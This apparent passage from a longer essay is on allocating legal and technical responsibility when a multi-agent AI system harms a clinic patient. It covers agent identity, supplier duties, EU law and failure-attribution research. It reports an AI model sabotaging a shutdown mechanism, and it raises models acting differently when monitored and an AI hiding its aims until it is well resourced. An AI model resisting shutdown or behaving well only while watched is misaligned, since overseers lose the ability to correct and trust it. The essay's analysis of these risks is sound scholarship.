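| Model | One agent, which includes every other customer's use of the same model | A penalty would fall on people who had nothing to do with the harm |
| Running copy | Four agents | They end with the task, and a restarted subagent would count as a new agent |
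| Task | One agent, which lasts as long as the run | It is unclear whether the outside matching tool belongs to it |
| Shared goal | One agent if all four aim to remove duplicates, or more if each aims only to finish its own part | Nobody can observe the goals directly |
| Legal wrapper | One agent, made up of everything that acts under the same certificate | The agents inside it may have conflicting goals |

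Counting each model as one system makes sense when the purpose is to correct a fault, because retraining the model changes every future copy, but it makes less sense for compensation. Counting each running copy or task as a separate system fits what investigators want to know, but leaves a court with nothing to penalise afterwards.

Arbel and colleagues favour shared goals in theory as the test of what counts as one agent, and use the legal wrapper as a practical substitute. The behaviour of two copies of a model does not reliably show whether they are pursuing the same goal. An agent can also change gradually, through new weights, new instructions and a growing memory, until it is unclear whether it is still the agent that caused the harm.

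Some evidence suggests that the boundary affects how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. This statement may also have worked in another way, for instance by evoking stories about machines that fight to survive.

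### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that does not depend on the law. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

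0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. This is evidence that it was choosing its direction to get the cheese.

The test can also separate goals from means. The mouse normally adapts to how slippery the ice is. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

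A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the new wiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the finished system usually does not.

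The clinic's matching tool is like the thermostat. If it follows a fixed rule about names and dates of birth, it applies that rule whether a match leads to a duplicate letter or a missed treatment. Its maker would probably have written a stricter rule if the maker had known about the treatments. So the tool and its maker together are an agent, but the tool alone is not. This fits the ordinary view that we should take complaints about the tool to the company.

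*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is about whether we can consistently interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, regardless of how the machine was created. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see everything relevant. On this view, we would have to judge the matching tool without considering its maker.

The subagents are less like the thermostat because they can respond to what they read, even though their weights stay fixed. If the cancelling subagent's prompt said that a cancellation would also delete the patient's referral, it would probably look for another command or ask for confirmation. The seller could check this by running the subagent many times with different warnings. If it changed its behaviour appropriately, it would pass the test, at least for the consequences described in the warnings. The matching subagent might also have compared addresses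 if the lead agent had told it what the matches were for.

The test is less helpful for deciding whether the clinic had one agent or four. Kenton and colleagues' method groups decisions by the goal they serve. They acknowledge that it wrongly treats a human and a robot as one agent when the two share exactly the same goal. If all the subagents aimed only to remove duplicates, the method would treat them as one agent, and it might include the manager too.

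The answer also depends on how much detail the investigator's model includes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system made up of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. They consider two models of this system accurate, a detailed one with two agents and a simpler one with a single agent. Passing the test does not establish moral responsibility, since the mouse passes it.

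### Can a penalty matter to something that does not care?

Sparrow held that punishment requires suffering. Arbel and colleagues reply that their proposal requires only that an AI system change its behaviour in response to penalties. They argue that an AI agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a task will take new obstacles into account, including the loss of money or computing power. They point out that even bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. They have also built an online simulation in which language models change their decisions as the legal consequences change.

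This is a good reply if penalties are meant to prevent harm. It does not satisfy people who want to punish someone who deserves it, so Danaher's retribution gap would remain. It also assumes that the AI knows about the penalty and has goals that the penalty would obstruct. The cancelling subagent's only goal was to finish a short job, and a fine six months later could not obstruct that goal. An instruction in its prompt to compare addresses would have been easier and more effective than the threat of a lawsuit.

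### Could owners hide behind the entity?

In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for damage they caused. Critics such as Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that legal personhood for AI need not excuse its makers and operators any more than a company's legal personhood excuses its directors. The makers and operators would still be responsible for what they themselves did, authorised or designed.

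Arbel and colleagues add that A-corps would make owners easier to find, and that an owner who ordered an AI to do something wrong could not use the A-corp to avoid responsibility. They defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps.

A seller could still hide behind A-corps by putting each customer's agent into a separate one with a few hundred dollars in its account. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to discourage people from creating too many, but these costs could be small compared with a large medical claim. Lawmakers would need to require enough capital or insurance to cover the harm an A-corp could plausibly cause. Otherwise, a patient could win in court and collect almost nothing. An A-corp that met this requirement might be better for the patient than a small clinic with no insurance.

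A related worry is that owning property would make a dangerous AI more powerful. It might behave well until it had enough money to do what it wanted. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what a registered A-corp owns. The second point applies only to AIs that register.

### Can the law deter a subagent that lasts ten minutes?

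A subagent that has shut down cannot pay a fine or learn from it. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, the A-corp pays instead, which gives the managing AI a reason to limit what its subagents can do and to check their work. Companies that employ temporary workers are in a similar position, since the worker may have left by the time a customer complains.

This works if whatever controls the A-corp lasts. An AI that ran a warehouse for years could lose money because of a careless subagent and stop using it. But the clinic's lead agent and the subagents ended with their tasks. Only the companies remained to change the prompts, permissions and choice of tool before the next run. For short jobs like this one, the law may need only thin identity, which would tell the patient whom to sue.

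### The practical case for AI personhood

The argument for making an AI system itself answer for harm is more persuasive when no human is left to do so. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it harms someone, and no responsible person can be found.

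Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and recombine to solve particular problems. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether such an agent is "really" a person. A society could let courts penalise an AI, for example, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The AI would need what they call an address, a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Companies have addresses because the law makes them register. An AI could register too, or have a cryptographic identity.

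Some proponents of this view compare an ownerless AI agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against it, because its owners may be far away or hidden behind several companies. If the owners do not settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or order its software shut down.

Comparing an ownerless AI to a ship is useful, but a ship is easier to seize. It is valuable, it can be in only one place, and its owners will often pay to get it back. An ownerless AI might have copies in several countries and very little money, and nobody would come to court to get it back. If the court could identify the company renting it servers, that company could still switch it off.

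A legal person can also be owed duties. New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017, and its status recognises the duties that local Māori people have towards the river, which they regard as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel similar duties towards an AI that had preserved its history for generations. This has little to do with paying for harm, and they see no need for an AI that is owed such duties to be liable as well, or the reverse.

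Arbel and colleagues' rules would make ownerless AIs less common, because every A-corp must have an identifiable human owner. When an owner died, the A-corp would presumably pass to the heirs with the rest of the estate, and they could decide whether to keep the AI running.

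## What suppliers of tools, computing power and models can know and prevent

Most of the views so far depend on whether anyone in the chain could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Matthias's gap exists only if nobody could have, and Thompson's tests are for finding somebody who could. Even a delegator who pays without argument will want to know which supplier to recover the money from.

In the clinic's case, the suppliers (the tool maker, the compute provider and the model developer) may each see nothing wrong in their own part. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that attacks on agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that were each authorised. Accidents can cause harm in the same way.

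### The tool maker

The tool maker could not tell that a match would lead to a cancellation, because its service received only the patient list. The request came through the seller's account, and the tool maker may never have heard of the clinic.

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in this secrecy because a task that needs little background can more easily go to a less trusted supplier. The clinic's patients would presumably agree, unless one of them lost an appointment as a result.

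The tool maker does know one thing better than its customers, which is how often its rule is likely to fail. Suppose a clinic has 20,000 patients, which makes about 200 million possible pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, about 6,800 pairs share one. If one pair in 50,000 also shares a full name, the number of pairs that the rule will wrongly merge is about:

6,800 ÷ 50,000 = 0.14

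Most clinics of this size would never have such a pair, but a tool maker that serves 1,000 of them should expect about 140. (The real number would probably be higher, because first names go in and out of fashion, so people born on the same day are more likely to share one.) The wrong merge was very unlikely at any one clinic, but the tool maker could have predicted that errors like it would happen somewhere, even without knowing what anyone used the matches for, though it had no idea how much harm an error would do.

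The tool maker's fault also depends on whether the tool gave a wrong answer or somebody misused a correct one. The answer was wrong if the tool was supposed to compare addresses, according to its documentation, and a bug made it skip them. But if the tool returned "possible match, check the address" and the matching subagent passed on only the word "match", the agent misused a correct answer.

The clinic's case is harder to classify. The tool applied its rule correctly, and the documentation may have stated the rule, but the tool still matched two different patients. The classification depends partly on what use the maker advertised. Matching on name and date of birth is good enough for removing duplicates from a mailing list, but a company that advertises the same rule for medical records is offering something unsafe, even if it describes the rule accurately.

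Terms of use seldom settle who is responsible. Their disclaimers may determine whether the seller or the tool maker bears a loss, but the patient never agreed to them. If an agent picks its own tool during a job, nobody at the seller may have read the terms.

The tool maker could easily have prevented the harm by comparing addresses or marking doubtful matches. Marking them would also have given the maker a much better claim to the adviser's excuse that Thompson discusses, because the agent would still have had a decision to make.

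### The compute provider

A company that rents out servers knows who holds the account, how they pay, how many machines they use and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the machines are working on, since customers can encrypt their data and contracts normally restrict staff access to it. In the clinic's case, it would have seen a paying customer use a small part of one server for a few minutes.

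Looking inside the machine would not have helped the provider's staff, because they would have had to read confidential medical records and could not have told a mistaken cancellation from a correct one without knowing the patients. Tomašev and colleagues propose running sensitive tasks in a sealed part of the machine, which would hide even more from the provider. The customer could check that the right program was running there before sending it any data.

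Policymakers have therefore focused on who the customers are and how much computing power they use. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers renting enough computing power to train the largest models, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

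*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a more limited power in the European Union. When regulators order a dangerous AI system off the market, they can in some circumstances ask online service providers to restrict access to its user interface. Regulators can use this power only after someone notices the danger, so it does not oblige providers to watch their customers.

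Identity checks would help when the delegator has disappeared, as in Krook's example of the anonymous user whose agent hires people. They would not have helped the clinic's patient, who knew which clinic to complain to. Shutting down the server would not have helped either, because the appointment would have stayed cancelled even if the provider had acted within a minute. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency stop works only if people can specify in advance what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to.

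The compute provider therefore has the best excuse of the three suppliers, as long as nobody has told it about a problem. If it receives a credible report that a customer's agents are breaking into other companies' networks, it has the knowledge and control to stop them and would be to blame for ignoring the report.

### The model developer

The model's developer influenced every step of the run, because the same model ran the lead agent and all three subagents, but the developer knew nothing about the clinic.

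It could still have tested the model in similar situations, for example by making up a hundred appointment books, each containing two patients with the same name and different addresses, and counting how often the model checked before cancelling. If the model rarely checked, more training might have corrected the habit for every customer at once. Gardhouse and colleagues think that developers can deal with some risks, such as a model repeating sensitive data from its training, more reliably than the companies that build on their models.

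Subagents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses. If the model tends to treat any list from a tool as correct, the checking subagent will probably accept the list for the same reason the cancelling subagent did. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a small number of models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could cause failures to spread. The model's developer is well placed to measure this tendency and to warn sellers against relying on the model to check its own work.

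Testing has limits, however. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost, and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and a second agent as chief executive, and the business did much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The task had hardly changed, but the new customers found new ways to exploit the system.

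Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular working environment. In the clinic's case, the seller and the clinic chose the tools and the environment. Models may also behave differently when they expect to be monitored, which makes test results less reliable.

As a more general precaution, Tomašev and colleagues suggest designing agents to stop and question requests that break no safety rule but are ambiguous in context. Such an agent might have noticed the two addresses and asked the manager about them. If it asked about every appointment, the manager would soon approve its requests without reading them, so the researchers recommend more questions when the stakes or uncertainty are high. A developer can encourage this habit in training, but a seller's instruction to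 finish quickly and avoid bothering the user could largely undo it.

It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for the model's general tendencies and for telling sellers about them. The seller is responsible for the particular combination of parts, because it chose them and could test them together.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has been taking effect in stages since August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it assigns duties to three main roles: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. In the clinic's case, these are the model developer, the seller and the clinic.

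The model developer has to give companies that build on its model enough information for a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could have serious effects across the EU. A voluntary code of practice sets out how. Signatories must test a model as part of an agent with tools as well as on single questions, and must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An error such as a wrongly merged patient record falls well outside all four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the code's 24 signatories, but Meta has refused to sign.

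The seller's main duties depend on whether its system counts as "high-risk". This category covers safety components of certain regulated products and uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that removes duplicate appointments may well not qualify. If a system is high-risk, the seller has to manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, make it suitably accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

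Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

The clinic's duties would be lighter. A deployer of a high-risk system has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to adopt all the oversight measures the provider recommends. They consider this a weakness because the deployer often has the most control over what an agent can do. The clinic could have required approval for every cancellation, but neither the seller nor the model developer could have made the clinic do so once the agent was in use.

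Information does not pass easily between the roles either. A model developer can probably satisfy its duty with a general warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes, and the seller has few ways to demand more detail. A 2026 amendment requires more when a company adapts someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and allow tests, unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

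The tool maker has none of the three roles, because the Act assigns them to those who supply or use a general-purpose model or an AI system, and a record-matching service with a fixed rule is neither. Gardhouse and colleagues call this gap perhaps the "thorniest" problem of many hands under the Act, because an agent's abilities and risks depend so much on its tools. A tool maker that used a trained model might itself count as a provider of an AI system, but its duties would still be light unless that system were high-risk.

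The Act relies mainly on contracts between such suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. A contract could work for the seller and the tool maker, which already had one and could have added a clause about addresses. If the agent finds a tool by itself, there may be no time to negotiate a contract.

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one body, such as the AI Office, collect the information that companies already report under the Act. This might reveal that one tool had caused trouble for several sellers, which no single seller could have discovered. It would work best if tool makers had to report too.

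### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, provides a right to compensation, whereas the AI Act does not give the patient a right to sue. Member states must implement the directive by 9 December 2026. It covers products that first go on the market or into service from that date, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones.

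People injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The explanatory paragraphs in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) count software as a product, even if customers only reach it through the cloud, and companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so a mistake in an electronic book is not a product defect, but a program that wrongly merges two correct records is defective. Many tools that agents use, such as a searchable database of drug doses, combine software with information, and courts will have to decide which of the two caused the injury.

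A component is anything that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. This includes "related services", digital services that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The seller is liable for a defective component if it supplied the component or agreed to the connection. The component's maker is liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either.

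The seller connected the matching tool, so the patient could sue the seller without finding out who made the tool. If the tool maker had changed its rule the night before, the seller could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect was new. Neither company could use its terms of service to limit the patient's claim. Whichever company paid the patient could usually try to recover money from the other, although a seller can agree to give up this right against a small software company.

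The outcome is less clear if the agent finds the tool itself. Under the explanatory paragraphs, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. The seller could argue that it did nothing more. The patient could reply that the seller designed the agent to choose tools, so a bad choice is a defect in the agent itself. The patient has the better argument, since under the same paragraphs a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm it causes. If the patient lost this argument, they could still claim against the tool maker, provided the tool was itself a defective product.

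These rules leave little room for Matthias's gap in matters of compensation. In his account, a manual that warns about errors can move responsibility from the manufacturer to the user, but under the European Union's directive a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence for some products. The test is what was known in the field, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence would fail in the clinic's case because people were confusing patients with the same name long before computers.

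Under its own defence, the tool maker is not liable as a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the seller's product or from the seller's instructions. This is close to asking whether the tool gave a wrong answer or the seller misused a right one. If the seller had told the tool maker to ignore addresses because comparing them was slow, only the seller would be liable.

Rented compute may count as a related service, because the agent cannot run without it. Internet access is excluded because a manufacturer cannot control it, but a seller has more control over which server it rents. This hardly matters in the clinic's case, since nothing was wrong with the server.

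The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A patient whose illness got worse because of the missed treatment could claim, but one who only lost a day's wages could not. The clinic could not claim for its damaged appointment book either. The clinic is not liable under the directive for using someone else's product, so a claim against it would have to rely on another area of law, such as negligence. If the clinic had developed the agent for its own use, it would count as a manufacturer.

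### Passing authority and accountability down the chain

The directive helps the patient after the harm, but it does not help the tool maker find out what its matches are for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes handling each step of a delegation more carefully, which might give the tool maker that information.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegate work only if someone can check the result, and otherwise divide the work further. The agent would pass on only the permissions the work requires, as with an A-corp's tokens. In areas such as healthcare, permissions would last only as long as the task, and some would need a human's approval. If a supplier began to behave suspiciously, its permissions and any it had passed on would end immediately.

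Each party would be accountable to the one that delegated work to it. Suppose A delegates work to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A often cannot monitor C, and B may not want to reveal who its suppliers are. B would therefore check C's work and send A a signed report, perhaps with a quality score, and an independent body could certify that B's checks were reliable. If C's mistake harmed A, A would claim against B under their contract, and B could not excuse itself by blaming C. B would then claim against C.

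In a long chain, each party may still be too far removed from the harm to be held responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. An AI agent has no money, so its acceptance of liability has practical effect only if a company has agreed to pay.

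Some of this would have helped the clinic. Checking the matches would have required someone to decide what proves that two records belong to one person, and addresses are an obvious answer. A firebreak before the cancellations would have required either the seller to accept liability or the agent to consult the manager. Consulting the manager has a danger that Tomašev and colleagues recognise. A manager who sees only a plausible list has little real control and may be there mainly to take the blame.

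The signed reports would have helped less. A report that the matching was complete, with a quality score of 0.99, would have been accurate for almost every patient on the list. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly on private data. Such a proof could show that the tool had followed its rule, but would not have revealed that the rule was faulty.

The proposal would mainly help customers learn more about their suppliers, but the tool maker needed to know more about its customer. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it. But they require a task's specification to include, at minimum, only roles, resource limits, reporting arrangements and certificates. The consequences of an error would be easy to add. Without revealing anything about a patient, the seller could have told the tool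 maker that a wrong match might cancel a medical treatment.

A tool maker might prefer not to receive this message, because it could then no longer claim ignorance and would have to improve its matching, charge more or refuse the work. That is a good reason to require the message. The requirement would do less to prevent deliberate crime, because a criminal can lie about the purpose or, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, divide a harmful job into parts that look innocent.

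### What each party knew and could do

In the clinic's case, at least the seller knew enough and had enough control to prevent the harm. The table applies if the clinic is in the EU, the agent and the matching tool went on the market after 8 December 2026, and the agent is not high-risk.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it is bound to do |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Manager | That a missed treatment can be dangerous, but not that an outside tool matched the records | Ask to see the list, though it would probably have looked correct | Take reasonable care in running the appointment book |
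| Clinic | What its patients needed, and that the agent could cancel appointments | Require approval for cancellations, with addresses shown | Care for the patient, explain what happened and rebook |
| Seller | That matches led to cancellations; it could have asked for the matching rule | Test the agent with two patients who share a name and birth date, and add an address check | Compensate the patient for injury from a defect in the agent or in the tool it connected |
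| Model developer | How the model tends to treat lists from tools, but nothing about the clinic | Train the model to question doubtful matches, and warn sellers about shared weaknesses | Tell sellers what the model can and cannot do; test for systemic risks if the model is among the most capable |
| Tool maker | Its rule and roughly how often it would fail, but not what a match would cause | Compare addresses or mark doubtful matches | Keep its contract with the seller; compensate the patient if the tool was defective, unless the seller's design or instructions caused the defect |
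| Compute provider | Who paid and how much computing power they used | Almost nothing before the cancellation | Keep its contract and obey lawful orders |
| The four agents | The contents of the lists, and perhaps where to find the addresses | Look up the addresses or ask the manager | Nothing, since they have no legal duties |

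## Can a bad outcome be traced to one agent?

Whichever company pays the patient, the seller will want to know which of the four agents went wrong to fix the product. Engineers use the term failure attribution for identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. If engineers could do this reliably, investigators would at least know which agent's instructions and tools to examine first.

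### The decisive error

The usual definition of the agent responsible for a failure comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats a run as a series of steps, with exactly one agent acting at each. A mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. A run can contain several decisive errors, so the responsible agent is the one that made the earliest.

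*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent found the right table. At step 16, another agent misread it, leaving out the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, and counting the one just below it instead. The wrong answer first appeared at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six, but the decisive error was at step 16, because a correct reading there would have led to the right count.

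The clinic's run is harder to classify. The lead agent could have asked for the check to include the addresses. The matching subagent could have questioned the merged record, and the cancelling subagent could have looked up the addresses before it acted. The checking subagent could have consulted the clinic's records and had the appointment restored. Any one of these corrections would have let the treatment go ahead. The lead agent's prompt came first, so the lead agent is responsible by this definition, but only if leaving out the addresses was a mistake.

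*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable, and the paper attributes the failure to the agent that should have caught it. On this definition, whether the checking subagent is responsible depends on what its job was. The lead agent had told it only to compare the cancellations with the merged list, and it did that correctly. If that was its whole job, the failure must belong to an earlier step.

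So two reasonable definitions can name different agents for the same run, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

### How often programs find it

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. One system, Magentic-One, was a hand-designed team of five agents. A program assembled the others to answer particular questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

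Language models then tried to find the same answers. They read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

By October 2026, the scores were much higher. A program by Deng and colleagues identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. It first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map, and prompts a language model to identify which correction would have turned the failure into a success.

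Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network on the numerical states inside a language model as it reads a trace. The network found the faulty step more often than any method they compared it with, on four datasets including Who&When.

Better models explain only part of this progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its method traces how errors spread and looks for agents stuck in a loop. It found the right step in 50.0% of the failures from automatically assembled systems and 32.8% of those from Magentic-One, up from 15.9% and 5.2% with the earlier approach of reading the whole log at once.

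If a program identifies the wrong step almost half the time, its diagnoses would be weak evidence against a company, but they can still be useful to a developer, who can check them. Deng and colleagues gave their program's diagnoses to a system that turns past failures into written advice for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system worked without the diagnoses.

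Tracing a piece of information to its source does not show who got it wrong. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. *BLADE* therefore examines how each agent used what it received, and whether it introduced, passed on or repaired an error. A map of the connections alone gave mixed results, but adding these judgements improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs tested.

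Applying this method to the clinic would require deciding whether the cancelling subagent merely passed on the tool's error. Guo and colleagues count accepting information without verifying it as a fault. The subagent committed that fault only if it should have verified the list, which cannot be determined from the trace.

### Errors planted on purpose

Labelling real failures is slow, and people can dispute the labels. Some researchers instead plant a known mistake in a run and test whether a program can find it. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, uses this method.

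In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted a mistake much like the one at the clinic. In their workflows, a series of components has to update a particular record. One component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, and nothing happens for several steps. Then a tool updates the wrong record without an error message, and a final check finds the mismatch. Zhu and Pu also tested the same five models on real failures that Chen and colleagues had collected.

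Programs find the exact step much more often when someone has planted the error:

| Test | Real failures | Planted errors |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Guo and colleagues, on runs of Magentic-One | 31.0% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, best result | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Zhu and Pu, best of five models | 24.3% | 97.2% |

Differences between the tasks, rather than planting, may explain some of the gap. Longer runs are harder, for example. Guo and colleagues' score fell to 56.1% on planted runs with more than seven agent steps, and many of the real runs were far longer. Zhu and Pu also shortened long requests in the real traces, which may have removed some of the evidence.

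Planting an error can leave clues that a real failure would not. Magentic-One's lead agent keeps a record of the instructions it gives. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs with planted errors, exactly one event in the log differed from this record, and that event was the planted error. A program could have found the error by comparing the log with the record, without understanding the failure. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing, but scores from tests that left it in could be too high.

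Planted errors are useful for comparing methods because the location of the mistake is known. They cannot show how well a method will work when several agents each did something questionable, or when the problem is something left undone. If the tool maker had switched off an address comparison the night before, the clinic's case would resemble a planted error, and a complete trace would probably expose it. In the original case, the tool followed its usual rule and the lead agent left out a check that nobody had requested.

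### What a fuller trace adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned badly or received bad information, and its output can look the same either way. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in these logs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the log.

The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failures from three systems. Its traces include each agent's instructions, the messages it could see and its exchanges with tools. With these full traces, a program using GPT-4o named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With the outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%.

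Access to the running system helped a little more. In these tests, the program proposed up to three suspect steps, re-ran the task up to each one, and changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. It then checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Chen and colleagues did not continue these re-runs to the end, because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and correcting one step often did not rescue the task. A decisive error is usually defined as a step whose correction would have rescued the task, so some failures may not have one.

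Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the program located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A badly divided task may look sensible until another agent tries to do its part. In the clinic, the lead agent's prompts came at the start, so mistakes in them may be hard to find.

Zhu and Pu tested which parts of a trace matter most. They gave the models several reduced versions, including one limited to fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. From that version, the models could tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but found where the mistake began in at most 0.5% of cases. Nearly all their wrong answers pointed to the later step where the damage became visible. When the researchers removed only the content of the agents' decisions, no model ever found the origin.

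A clinic with ordinary monitoring software could be in the same position. Its log would show that the cancelling subagent changed the appointment book, and an investigator might stop there.

Sometimes the evidence does not support any single answer. Zhu and Pu made pairs of traces that looked identical to the models even though the mistake had begun in different places, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed traces, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first helped three of the five models, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. A model's confident diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that the trace shows where the mistake began.

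### How complete is the chain?

Nian and colleagues propose measuring whether a record is good enough to trace responsibility. Their "attribution completeness" is the share of actions for which the record contains the full chain, from the user through the agents and tools to the service that carried out the action. If the clinic's agent cancelled 40 appointments, and the record connected 30 of them to the manager's request but showed only the subagent for the other 10, attribution completeness would be 75%. A second measure, chain depth, is the average length of the chains an auditor can recover.

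Software that checks each tool call before it runs can produce much of this record with little delay. One such program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and signed its records so that others could detect tampering. But it recorded the agent that made the call more reliably than the chain of agents behind it, which would link the call to a person.

The record also has to contain the right details. If the clinic had a rule against cancelling an appointment without comparing addresses, an auditor would need to know which fields the agents had compared. Nian and colleagues show that leaving out one required field can make it impossible to decide whether anyone broke a rule, however much else the log contains.

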